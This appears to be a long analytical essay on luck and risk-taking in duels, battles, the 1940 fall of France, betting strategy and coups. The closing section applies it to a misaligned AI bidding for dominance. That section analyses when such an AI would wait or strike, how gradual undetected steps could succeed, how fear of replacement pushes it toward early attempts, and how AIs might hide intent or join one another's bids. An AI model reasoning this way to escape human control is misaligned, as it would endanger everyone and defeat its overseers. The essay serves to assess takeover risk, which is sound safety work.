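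An old puzzle about a three-way duel shows how much this can matter. Anna always hits, Ben hits 80 percent of the time and Carl hits half the time. They draw lots for the order and take turns shooting until only one is alive. Anna and Ben shoot at each other, because each is the other's most dangerous opponent. Carl does best to miss on purpose until Anna or Ben is dead, since he then gets the first shot at the survivor.

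If Anna's turn comes before Ben's, she kills him, and Carl then has a 50 percent chance of killing her. If Ben's turn comes first, she has a 20 percent chance of surviving his shot and a 10 percent chance of surviving both his and Carl's. Although nobody makes a mistake, Carl, the worst shot, survives most often, 52 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Anna and 18 percent for Ben. In a duel against Ben alone, Anna would survive 60 percent of the time.

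Anna loses this advantage only because the others know how good she is. If they thought she was harmless and shot only at each other, she could miss on purpose until one of them was dead, then shoot the survivor before he got another turn. Her chance of survival would rise from 30 percent to 100 percent. Similarly, the success of an AI that wanted to dominate would depend largely on whether people recognized its abilities and intentions in time to unite against it. Even if they recognized both in time, rival governments might compete for its help instead.

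Shared interests can also let a less intelligent side win by committing itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who locks the steering wheel will beat any opponent who wants to live, however intelligent, as long as the opponent sees it in time. Nuclear deterrence partly works like this. Weisiger argues that an AGI would not protect a country from an enemy's nuclear weapons, because one successful strike could do intolerable damage. People could use such threats against a misaligned AI only if they could threaten something it valued, such as the computers it runs on. The AI could also make threats of its own.

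Shared interests also make cooperation possible. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so a player has no reason to accept an offer from an opponent. A government and an AI might both gain from a deal in which the AI received computing power or legal protections in return for useful work. Such a deal could make a fight less attractive to the AI, but it could also give it resources it would otherwise have had to fight for.

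## Does luck even out over the course of a war?

Luck evens out over a war if there are many engagements and the luck in each is independent of the others. A broken code or a wrong guess about where the enemy will attack affects many engagements at once, so its effects don't even out. A wrong guess of this kind helped Germany defeat France in six weeks in 1940. Statistical studies find that wars are hard to predict, but this may be partly because nobody has measured the armies' skill properly.

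### Many engagements with separate luck

Suppose two armies fight a series of equally important engagements, and the army that wins more of them wins the war. The stronger army has a 55 percent chance in each, and no result affects the next. In 101 engagements it wins 55.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so it has an 84 percent chance of winning the war. In 1,001 engagements it wins about 551 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, and its chance of winning the war is over 99.9 percent.

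The calculation is the same as for poker hands, but luck averages out faster here because the standard deviation of a single engagement is about ten times the edge. For Libratus against the professionals, the standard deviation of a single hand was almost a hundred times the edge.

### Attrition

In a real war, results do affect one another, because an army that loses soldiers in the morning has fewer to fight with in the afternoon. The engineer Frederick Lanchester described this with two equations in 1916:

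d*R*/d*t* = −*gG*  and  d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

*R* and *G* are the numbers of red and green soldiers, and *r* and *g* are the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Dividing the equation for one side's losses by the equation for the other's and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant during the battle. An army's fighting strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number, as MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models*. If 12 soldiers fight 10 equally good ones, 12² − 10² = 44, so the larger side has about 6.6 soldiers (√44) left when the smaller side has none.

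These equations contain no luck. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls this an extreme form of determinism in which "the winner always wins".

*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) analyzes a version of Lanchester's model that includes luck. Soldiers fall one at a time. If *R* red soldiers of fighting strength *r* face *G* green soldiers of strength *g*, the next to fall is green with probability *rR*/(*rR* + *gG*). When 12 soldiers face 10 equally good ones, the larger side has a 12/22, or 55 percent, chance of inflicting the first loss and a 77 percent chance of winning the battle.

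For equally good soldiers, Kearney and Martin's approximation for the chance that an army of *M* beats an army of *N* is

*P* ≈ Φ( ½(*M*² − *N*²) / √(⅓(*M*³ + *N*³)) )

Φ is the bell-curve function used earlier for poker. Making both armies four times as large doubles the number in the outer brackets, so luck matters less in larger battles:

| Larger army | Smaller army | Chance that the smaller army wins |
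|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 23% |
| 120 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 35% |

The last row shows that luck still matters in a large battle if the armies are almost equal.

The smaller army can win only if the two armies become equally strong at some point, after which each has about an even chance of winning. The chance that they ever become equal is therefore about twice the smaller army's chance of winning. When 120 soldiers face 100, it is about 2 percent. In a large and unequal battle, the stronger side will probably lead throughout.

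Small random setbacks can't save the weaker side in such a battle, but the model assumes that the armies meet head-on with all their soldiers. An army of 100 loses to an equally good army of 130, but if it can fight the 130 in two groups of 65, one after the other, it wins with 39 soldiers left. MacKay notes that this agrees with the military maxim that a commander should almost never divide his forces. Somebody who only counted soldiers would see this victory as a lucky upset.

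Lanchester's equations leave out surprise, terrain and much else. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, simulations of particular historical battles have poorly matched what happened.

### Luck shared between engagements

An army that can read the enemy's messages has an advantage in every battle until the enemy changes the code. A storm can ground all of one side's aircraft on the same day. The correlation *r* between the results of two engagements measures how much luck they share. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the same side always wins both. If *r* is the same for every pair, *n* engagements reduce the effect of luck only as much as this number of independent ones:

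effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. With *r* = 0.1, even a million engagements count for no more than ten independent ones.

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook. If the stronger army wins 55 percent of engagements overall, it means that a victory in one raises its chance in any other from 55 to 59.5 percent. But it has a large effect on a long war, as these bell-curve estimates of the stronger army's chance of winning most engagements show:

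| Engagements | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 63% | 62% | 59% |
| 101 | 84% | 76% | 62% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 83% | 62% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | 84% | 62% |

In the last column, the shared luck in effect sets the stronger army's win rate for the whole war, and fighting more engagements doesn't change it. The rate averages 55 percent across wars, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. In a long war, the army wins most engagements if its rate is above 50 percent, which happens about 62 percent of the time.

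A bigger edge still helps. With the same correlation, an army that wins 70 percent of engagements on average would win about 92 percent of long wars.

Luck also doesn't even out if one engagement matters much more than the rest. If a war consists of 100 skirmishes and one battle that counts as much as 50 of them, the winner of the battle almost always wins the war, so the stronger army's chance of winning the war falls back to 55 percent.

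Measuring *r* directly would require many wars between the same two armies under the same conditions, so any figure for a real war is a guess. But the war of 1940 shows how one shared mistake can affect a whole campaign.

### The German attack on France

Germany first planned to make its main attack through Belgium, where the Allies expected it. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the plan crash-landed in Belgium because of pilot error. In February Hitler adopted a different plan, based on an idea of General Erich von Manstein, though historians disagree about how much the crash contributed to the change. Under the new plan, an attack in the north would draw the best Allied troops into Belgium. Most of the German tanks would drive through the hilly forests of the Ardennes, cross the river Meuse around Sedan and head for the English Channel, cutting off the Allies from behind.

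The Germans did not have overwhelming numbers. Tropics of Meta's *The Nazi "Miracle"* (2018) lists about 3 million soldiers and 2,439 tanks for Germany, and almost 3.8 million soldiers and 4,204 tanks for the Allies. The French air force alone had about as many combat aircraft as Germany. In *Trying Not to Lose It*, Shuster (2023) considers the two sides roughly equal except in the air, where he thinks Germany was stronger.

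Germany committed all its armored units to the offensive. If it had failed, none would have been left to resist a counterattack. The tanks were vulnerable on the narrow Ardennes roads, at the river crossing and on the way to the coast, when their flank grew longer every day. German commanders could not know whether the Allies would attack at any of these points.

The Allies had a chance to attack at each of them. In History Hit's *How a Couple of Weeks of German Brilliance in 1940*, the historian James Holland describes an enormous traffic jam in the Ardennes. Allied reconnaissance crews reported it, but commanders did not believe them. Holland thinks that bombing the columns could have ended the offensive. Jennings (2024) writes in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* that three German armored divisions almost failed to gain a foothold at the Meuse. General Heinz Guderian then continued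 towards the coast against orders, calling his advance a "reconnaissance in force". The French launched no serious counterattack against his exposed flank.

Shuster finds three main faults in Allied planning: the Allies aimed only to avoid defeat, put too little force where the Germans attacked, and prepared for only one German course of action. Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, was sure that the main attack would come through central Belgium. He drew up three versions of his plan, but they differed mainly in how far the Allies would advance to meet it. In March he assigned the French Seventh Army, much of which he had earlier meant to hold in reserve near Reims, to rush into the Netherlands. Because of the same wrong assumption, he sent the best Allied troops into the trap and used up the reserve that might have rescued them. Once the tanks reached the Channel, the armies in Belgium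 were cut off even where they had fought well.

Historians disagree about how likely the German plan was to work, and those discussed here give no numerical odds:

- Frieser (1995), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the campaign, argues that both sides had sound armies and sound plans, and that the result depended on how they carried out those plans amid friction and the fog of war. He thinks the Allied leaders had good reason for confidence and many German generals had good reason to fear disaster.
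- Holland says that the plan's chance of success was "not a very high one" and attributes the victory half to German brilliance and half to French failings.
- Jennings credits German audacity, missed French opportunities and sheer luck.
- Lloyd Clark, according to a review of his book in New York Journal of Books, *Blitzkrieg*, thinks the French could have seriously disrupted or even stopped the advance on several occasions if they had concentrated their tanks.
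- Shuster puts most of the blame on planning, and thinks Gamelin had set up his forces to fail before the fighting began.

Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* rejects the description of the campaign as a mixture of gambling, coincidence and opportunism, arguing that these are normal parts of war.

Shuster is right that planning for only one possibility was a serious mistake, but Gamelin's assumption had matched the German plan until February. His mistake left the Allies dependent on luck, which then went against them. The German victory is weak evidence of how good the odds were, because a plan with a 60 percent chance of success is only three times as likely to succeed as one with a 20 percent chance.

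Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, came to support the plan because he expected a conventional attack to become a long war of attrition that Germany could not win. In the first calculation above, the weaker army has a 45 percent chance of winning each engagement but less than one chance in a thousand of winning most of 1,001, so even a gamble with a 20 percent chance of success would improve its odds.

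Germany won the campaign but lost the war. The Channel protected Britain, which went on fighting. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, it again kept little in reserve, but the Red Army had more soldiers and more room to retreat than the French, and recovered from its early defeats. A long war can even out the luck of its first weeks only if the unlucky side survives.

### How well strength predicts victory

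The political scientist Stephen Biddle writes that theories of victory usually emphasize numbers, technology or how armies use their forces, a classification The Dupuy Institute discusses in *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). The standard index of national strength combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. In *Military Power* (2006), Biddle writes that the standard measures are "no better than coin flips" at predicting military results.

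Expert forecasts can also be very wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, academics, officials and officers used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgment to estimate American casualties. Biddle reports that the best estimate was more than twice the actual number and the next best was six times too high. Most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. Forecasters can be wrong about losses and still right about who will win, so these errors are not evidence that the war could have gone either way.

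*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) studied militarized disputes between countries, which include threats and clashes as well as wars. It found that the ratio researchers usually use to compare the two sides' strength predicted the outcome barely better than random guessing. Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data that improved on guessing about ten times as much. Much of the apparent randomness had come from the way researchers combined the data.

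A country's wealth also helps explain how well its army fights. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier, as measured by the ratio of casualties. Developed countries tend to have better equipment and better-trained troops. But a poorer army can still win if it is large enough.

Governments that start wars presumably know more about their own plans than any outside forecaster. They won more than 70 percent of their wars before 1900 but only about a third since 1945, according to Lindley and Schildkraut, who take this as a sign that miscalculation has become more common. Some of these governments may have known their chances were poor and gambled anyway, as Germany did in 1940, and a war can also end without a clear winner. But the figures are a reason not to assume that whoever chooses when to attack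 will probably win.

All these studies can understate the importance of strength, because governments tend to avoid wars they expect to lose. A very weak country usually gives in to a very strong one without fighting. In the wars that do happen, the sides are often closely matched, or the weaker side makes up for its weakness with determination. So although the side with fewer resources has won about half of all modern wars, a randomly chosen weak country would not necessarily have an even chance against a strong one.

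### Skill that nobody has measured

A result that involves almost no luck can still be unpredictable to an observer who lacks the relevant information. Suppose a chess engine plays 1,000 games against amateurs and changes seats at random. An observer who doesn't know which seat the engine is in will guess the winner correctly about half the time, while one who does know will be right almost every time.

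Biddle thinks studies of war have often lacked information about how armies use their forces. He argues that since about 1900, weapons have become so deadly that large groups of soldiers can't survive moving in the open. Successful armies spread out, use cover, keep the enemy under fire while small units advance, and hold reserves behind the front. He calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and an army that hasn't learned it can lose badly despite good weapons and many soldiers. His examples are Iraq in 1991, which used good equipment poorly, and North Vietnam from 1965 to 1972, which used worse equipment well.

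If Biddle is right, some apparent upsets were victories for the more skillful side. But people can easily credit skill after any upset, since the winner will usually have done something well. To separate skill from luck, researchers need to rate both armies before the fighting starts and then check how often the better-rated one wins. A high success rate would put an upper limit on the role of luck, while a low one could be due to either luck or bad ratings.

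For an army deciding whether to fight, missing information can have the same effect as shared luck. Suppose the army has a new weapon but doesn't know whether the enemy has a defense against it. The army would win 70 percent of engagements if the enemy has no defense and 40 percent if it does, and the army considers the two cases equally likely. Its average chance of winning an engagement is 55 percent, as in the first calculation, but its chance of winning most of 1,001 engagements is only about even, because the enemy either has the defense throughout the war or never has it. If a spy found out beforehand, the army could fight only when the enemy had no defense, and it would then be almost certain to win most of the engagements.

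## When does it pay to stake everything on a single attempt?

Staking everything on a single attempt makes sense when every alternative is worse. A player who faces bad odds on every bet does best to make a few large bets. With an edge, many small bets are better unless time is short. Someone who can try only once should do so if the chance of success is above a threshold that depends on how good success, failure and waiting would be. Coups are the best-recorded real attempts of this kind, and about half of those since 1950 succeeded.

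### Small bets and large bets

Suppose Anna has 10 units of money and will stop when she has 20 or nothing. On each bet, she wins the amount she stakes with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. If she stakes all 10 units at once, her chance of reaching 20 is *p*.

To find her chance with one-unit bets, Random's *Timid Play*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, looks at what happens after a single bet. Let *f*(*x*) be her chance of reaching the target *a* when she has *x* units. After the next bet she has either one unit more or one unit less, so

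*f*(*x*) = *p* *f*(*x* + 1) + *q* *f*(*x* − 1)

Rearranging this gives

*f*(*x* + 1) − *f*(*x*) = (*q*/*p*) × [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − 1)]

Each extra unit therefore adds *q*/*p* times as much to her chance as the unit before it did. Her chance is 0 with no money and 1 at the target, and adding up the steps in between gives the gambler's ruin formula:

*f*(*x*) = (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*x*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*a*)

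When *p* is exactly one half, all the steps are equal and the chance is *x*/*a*.

If Anna wins 55 percent of her bets, *q*/*p* is 0.818. Its tenth power is 0.134 and its twentieth is 0.018, so her chance of getting from 10 units to 20 is 0.866/0.982, or 88 percent. Bets of two units are equivalent to one-unit bets by a player who has 5 and wants 10, so the same formula covers larger stakes:

| Stake per bet | Wins 55% of bets | Wins 50% | Wins 45% |
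|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 units | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 5 units | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| All 10 units | 55% | 50% | 45% |

If Anna bets one unit at a time, she needs about 76 bets on average to finish, whether her chance of winning each bet is 55 or 45 percent. Much of the luck evens out over that many bets, which helps her at 55 percent and hurts her at 45 percent.

In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that at unfavourable odds no strategy beats bold play. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, defines bold play as staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Bold play can take several bets. If Anna has 5 units, wants 20 and wins 45 percent of her bets, she should stake 5 and then, if she wins, 10. She reaches her target 20 percent of the time this way, compared with 3 percent if she bets one unit at a time.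 General Halder's support for the risky attack on France in 1940 followed the same logic.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem about bold play assumes that the player cares only about reaching the target, may stake any amount she has, and has the same chance of winning every bet, regardless of her stake or how much money she has left. According to *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018), the theorem still holds if all stakes must be whole numbers, but it can fail if other assumptions are not met.

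Dubins found an exception when the chance of winning depends on the player's fortune. Suppose Anna wins 45 percent of her bets while she has 10 units or fewer, but 60 percent once she has more than 10. Staking all 10 units gives her a 45 percent chance of reaching 20, but betting one unit at a time gives her a 57 percent chance. An army that captures weapons or gains allies with each victory is in a similar position, so it may do better to start small even if the odds are against it at first.

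A limit on stakes can also make bold play a mistake. Suppose Anna has 49 units, wants 100 and may stake at most 30 at a time. If she stakes 30 and loses, she has 19 left, and three wins in a row would bring her only to 98. If she stakes 29 and loses, she has 20 left and can reach exactly 100 with three wins. When each win is very unlikely, needing three wins rather than four makes her much more likely to recover from the loss, so staking 29 is better. Schweinsberg proves that for some limits bold play is suboptimal at all unfavourable odds.

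Random's *Optimal Strategies* describes infinitely many strategies besides bold play that are also optimal at unfavourable odds. With 12 units and a target of 20, for example, Anna can stake 8, as bold play requires, or only 2, so that a loss leaves her with 10. But under all of these strategies, she stakes everything when she has exactly half her target.

The theorem about small bets says that when the odds are even or in the player's favor and there is a minimum bet, betting the minimum every time is optimal. If there is no minimum, a player with an edge has no best strategy, because she can always improve her chance of success by betting less. If Anna has a 55 percent chance of winning each bet, switching from one-unit to half-unit bets raises her chance of success from 88 to 98 percent, and small enough bets bring it as close to 100 percent as she likes.

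This theorem does not account for time, but a player can finish much sooner with very little added risk. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, consider a player who has $100, wants $200 and wins 60 percent of her bets. Betting one dollar at a time almost always succeeds but takes 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of her money each time takes 45 rounds and succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. If she stakes all $100 at once, her chance of success is 60 percent.

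In all these cases, the casino accepts any bet the player offers, but a real opponent also chooses how much to risk. *New inequalities for probability functions in the two-person red-and-black game* (2018) discusses a version in which two players bet against each other. Under certain conditions, bold play is the disadvantaged player's best strategy against an opponent who stakes one unit at a time.

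### Betting against a deadline

Ekhad and Zeilberger also ask what a player with an edge should do if she can make at most *T* more bets. They work backwards from the deadline. If *f*(*i*, *T*) is her best chance with *i* units and *T* bets left, then

*f*(*i*, *T*) = the largest value of *p* *f*(*i* + *s*, *T* − 1) + *q* *f*(*i* − *s*, *T* − 1) over all allowed stakes *s*

With one bet left, Anna has to stake all 10 units to have any chance of reaching 20, and succeeds 55 percent of the time. Allowing her a second bet doesn't improve her chances. With three bets, she should stake 5 first. If she wins, she stakes 5 again, and if that bet loses, she stakes the 10 she has left. If she loses the first bet, she stakes her remaining 5 and, if that wins, stakes all 10. This plan succeeds whenever she wins at least two of the three bets, which happens 57.5 percent of the time.

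The same idea works for any odd number of bets, as long as she can stake fractions of a unit. Her best plan reaches the target exactly when she wins more than half of the bets, so she has the same chance as the stronger army in the earlier example of independent engagements. That chance is 63 percent with 11 bets and 84 percent with 101.

### Why a player with an edge holds something back

Many players have no fixed target and want to keep playing and growing richer. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asks how much such a player should stake if she has an edge and can bet her winnings again. Staking everything every time gives the highest average wealth, but almost all players who do this go broke. After ten even-money bets with a 55 percent chance of winning each, the average player has 2.6 times her original money. About one player in 400 wins all ten bets and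 has 1,024 times what she started with, while the rest have nothing.

Kelly instead looks at how fast the player's money grows in the long run. If she stakes a fraction *k* of it each time, the growth rate per bet is

*G* = *p* log(1 + *k*) + *q* log(1 − *k*)

This is largest when *k* = 2*p* − 1, which is 10 percent of her money when *p* = 0.55. As *k* approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, so a player who follows this rule never stakes everything on a bet she could lose. Kelly shows that in an endless game she will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead.

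A player who has a 55 percent chance of winning each bet and stakes 10 percent of her money each time will double it about every 138 bets. If she wrongly believes her chance is 60 percent, she will stake 20 percent, and her money will not grow in the long run.

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) reports a test of how people bet when they know their edge. The 61 players, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, each got $25 to bet for half an hour on a simulated coin that they were told would land heads 60 percent of the time. They could keep their winnings up to $250. Staking between 10 and 20 percent of their money each time would have given them a 95 percent chance of reaching the maximum, but only 21 percent of players reached it, and 28 percent went bust. Eighteen people staked everything on a single toss, some of them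 on tails. The players were risking money they had just received, so they may have been more reckless than they would be with their own savings.

Kelly's rule does not apply to every gamble. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, because a loss doesn't reduce what he can bet next week. If play stops after a fixed number of bets, Kelly writes, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being rich and being broke.

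### The threshold for a single attempt

Someone who plans to seize power usually can't divide the risk into small bets. A small rebellion may bring much the same punishment as a large one, and it warns the government. The plotter then has to choose between making the attempt and waiting.

Let *S* be the value of success, *F* the value of failure and *W* the value of waiting, including any chance to try later. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. This is more than *W* when

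*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose a colonel is thinking about overthrowing the president. He values success at 100, failure at 0, and keeping his present post at 60. He should act only if his chance of success is above 60 percent. He can't use these numbers to work out how much he ought to value his post, because valuing it at 60 just means that he would give it up for anything better than a 60 percent chance of ruling the country.

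The threshold changes with his circumstances:

| Situation | *S* | *F* | *W* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He can keep his post | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| His chance will rise to 80% if he waits a year | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| The same, but the plot has a one-in-four risk of exposure and failure during that year | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| The president is about to arrest him | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
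| Failure would also mean death for his family | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Another country would give him a comfortable exile after a failure | 100 | 40 | 60 | 33% |

Suppose the colonel's chance of success today is 65 percent. If it will rise to 80 percent next year and he can safely wait, he should wait. If he has to retire next month, he can't try later, so the threshold falls from 80 percent to whatever retirement is worth to him. The threshold also falls if his chance is shrinking. If the president is training a new guard that will reduce it to 30 percent, a later attempt is worth less than his post, so the threshold is the 60 percent his post is worth, and he should act now. He would act at even worse odds if he also expected the guard to force him out of his post.

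The rule also explains Anna's decisions. If reaching 20 units is worth 1 to her and going broke is worth 0, *W* is her chance of reaching 20 by smaller bets. With a 55 percent chance of winning each bet and plenty of time, *W* is 0.88, so she shouldn't stake everything. With only three bets left, *W* falls to 0.575, which is slightly better than a single bet at 55 percent. If she wins only 45 percent of her bets and her smaller bets are one unit each, *W* is 0.12, and she should stake everything at once.

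### How often coups succeed

In the standard dataset of coups, 227 of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, or 49.7 percent. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of the government. It counts an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet coup of 1991, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. The figure overstates how often coups bring lasting control, which requires holding power for much longer than a week.

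The success rate of coup attempts peaked around 1970 and 1980, then declined until about 2000. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence of improvement, because if each attempt had an even chance, luck would produce at least 12 successes in 18 about 12 percent of the time. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024) uses a later version of the data, in which 245 of 491 attempts succeeded, again almost exactly half.

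These counts are not final, because Powell and Thyne (2026) have announced substantial revisions to their data. They have already added the attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the country's military ruler in the capital. The government regained control within hours, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Other researchers count differently. The political scientist Joan Timoneda cites a rival dataset called Colpus and writes that coup-makers fail more often than they succeed.

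The chance of success can also differ from one attempt to another, even if the average is one half. In Qi's data, plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela. If every attempt in Venezuela had had an even chance, the probability of 13 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000.

### Why half of attempts does not mean half of plots

Most people who would like to overthrow a government never try. Qi counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4 percent, and concludes that plotters usually act only when they think their chances are good. The success rate among actual attempts can therefore be much higher than a typical plotter's chance of success would be.

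Suppose there are 1,000 groups of plotters. 100 of them are strong, with a 60 percent chance of success each, and the other 900 are weak, with a 10 percent chance each. If every group judges its chance correctly and acts only when it is above 50 percent, only the strong groups act, and 60 percent of attempts succeed. If 25 weak groups overestimate their chances and act too, the success rate falls to 50 percent. If all 1,000 groups acted, it would be 15 percent.

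Powell and Thyne also exclude plots that the authorities stopped before anyone openly moved against the leader. If the authorities stopped one plot in three at that stage and half of the rest succeeded, only a third of all plots would succeed. Nobody can count such plots reliably, because some stay secret and governments sometimes invent others to justify repression. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes thwarted conspiracies in its dataset, but it faces the same difficulty.

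Qi uses a version of the threshold rule to explain why 49.9 percent of attempts succeed. He argues that the gains from success and the losses from failure are both enormous and hard to measure, and treats them as roughly equal. If so, plotters should act only when their chance of success is above 50 percent, and he takes the actual rate as partial support for this.

The figure is weaker support than it seems. If every plotter judged the odds correctly and acted only when the chance of success was above 50 percent, many would have chances well above that, and more than half of attempts would succeed. If their chances were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, for example, 75 percent would succeed. A rate of one half suggests that many plotters either overestimated their chances or were willing to act on lower ones. Qi notes that some plotters are irrational, and that others act to save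 themselves. In 1971 Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, who was trying to remove him from his military command. Amin stood to lose that command if he did nothing, so he had reason to accept worse odds than an officer with a secure career.

The success rate of coups doesn't by itself show whether the plotters were overconfident or desperate. Researchers would also need to know what the plotters believed about their chances and what they expected to happen if they waited. A plotter who survives a failed coup has reasons to misreport both.

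Governments try to influence these decisions through what political scientists call coup-proofing. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* distinguishes two methods. Governments can divide the armed forces into rival units, which makes a coup harder to organize. They can also give the army more money and equipment, which makes officers more content to wait and so raises their threshold. But this can also raise the officers' chance of success if they do act.

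## What do uncertain odds imply for an AI that might bid for dominance?

Uncertain odds give a misaligned AI a reason to hold back only if it has something to lose by failing. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose, so even a poor chance of success may look attractive. Luck also protects people less if an AI can advance in small steps or wait until it is stronger, or if many AIs try.

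### From luck to safety

The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. Conflict contains luck that no amount of skill can remove.
2. An AI can bid for dominance, meaning lasting control over all its rivals, only once, so good and bad luck can't even out.
3. Even an AI far more capable than people would therefore have a real chance of failing.
4. Failure would be worse for the AI than waiting, trading with people or doing as they ask.

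If all this is true and the chance of failure is large enough, a sensible AI would not make the attempt.

Weisiger comes close to the first part of this argument when he writes that even a perfect intelligence's best plan would remain a gamble. Conflict almost certainly involves such luck, but that doesn't tell us how much. Fog of War chess involves some too, yet the program Obscuro won all 1,000 of its games against an opponent that moved at random, because a large enough gap in ability makes upsets rare. In games, the weaker side's mistakes limit the stronger side's edge, and nobody has measured how many mistakes people would make in a conflict with an AI.

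However, the first AI to consider a bid would probably not be nearly certain of success. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), expect weaker AIs to come earlier and to have more reason for doubt. For example, a weaker AI might suspect that its developers set up an apparent opportunity as a test. If it would succeed at 95 percent of real opportunities but thinks only one apparent opportunity in ten is real, its chance of success is 9.5 percent.

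### Small steps instead of one attempt

A player with an edge does better with many small bets than with one large bet. An AI that is good at gaining money, allies and influence might therefore never need to risk everything at once.

Small steps carry a risk that small casino bets don't, because somebody may notice where the steps lead. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of giving the AI away, its chance of completing them all undetected is only 37 percent. At 0.1 percent per step, it is 90 percent. Gradual progress is therefore a good strategy for the AI only if almost every step looks harmless.

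It also gives people many opportunities to refuse the next step. But each step they allow can make the AI more useful to them and harder to refuse, so these opportunities may be worth less over time.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI that expects to grow stronger can wait, unless it expects its developers to replace it or a rival to overtake it. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of success now and would have a 90 percent chance in two years if it hasn't been replaced. It cares only about success, so failing and being replaced are equally bad. If it has a 20 percent chance of being replaced each year, waiting gives it a 0.8² × 0.9 = 58 percent chance of success, so it should wait. If the yearly chance of replacement is 50 percent, waiting gives it only 22.5 percent, so it should act now.

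In this example, frequent replacement makes an early attempt more likely but cuts the AI's overall chance of success from 58 to 30 percent. This holds only if the AI regards replacement as a loss, because an AI that expects its successor to pursue the same aims can leave the attempt to the successor.

Patience also makes failed attempts rarer. If AIs judge their odds correctly and act only when they have at least a 90 percent chance of success, at least nine in ten attempts will succeed on average. People might then never see a failed attempt to warn them. Years without any attempt would be weak evidence that AIs were content to comply, because AIs waiting for better odds would behave the same way.

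### Attempts by several AIs

A bid for dominance may be a bad gamble for each AI even if at least one of them is likely to succeed. If seven AIs each make a bid with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all seven fail is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent.

Real attempts would not be independent. Copies of one model would share many strengths and weaknesses, and all the AIs would face some of the same defenses. A failed attempt would also warn the defenders. The table shows how much these assumptions matter when the first AI has a 10 percent chance in every case:

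| Assumption | Chance that at least one of seven succeeds |
|---|---|
| The attempts are independent | 52% |
| Defenses are equally likely to be weak (18% chance per attempt) or strong (2%) | 44% |
| Each failure halves the next AI's chance | 19% |
| All attempts would succeed or all would fail | 10% |

If each failure halves the next AI's chance, even an endless series of attempts has only a 19 percent chance of producing a success. But later AIs may also be more capable. If each one's added capability doubles its chance, this cancels the effect of the warning from earlier failures, and the chance of at least one success returns to 52 percent.

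The calculation also assumes that seven AIs want to try. AIs with different aims would be rivals, since lasting control by one would prevent the others from achieving their aims. Some might help people stop an attempt, while others might join it in return for a share of the gains.

### Humanity's side of the gamble

Humanity cannot replay a loss either. A 10 percent chance of success might persuade an AI not to try, but it would be an enormous risk for everyone else. If the world faced a separate 10 percent risk every year, the chance of at least one defeat within ten years would be about 65 percent.

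People may accept such risks one at a time. A reader of *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay on how AGI could affect relations between countries, describes an arms race in which officials repeatedly accept another 5 percent risk to keep up with their rivals. Ten independent 5 percent risks give about a 40 percent chance of disaster.

Luck still helps the side that would otherwise almost certainly lose. If it lowers an AI's chance of success from 99 to 90 percent, it makes humanity ten times as likely to survive the attempt. But people would be better off if the AI made no attempt.

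### War as a costly lottery

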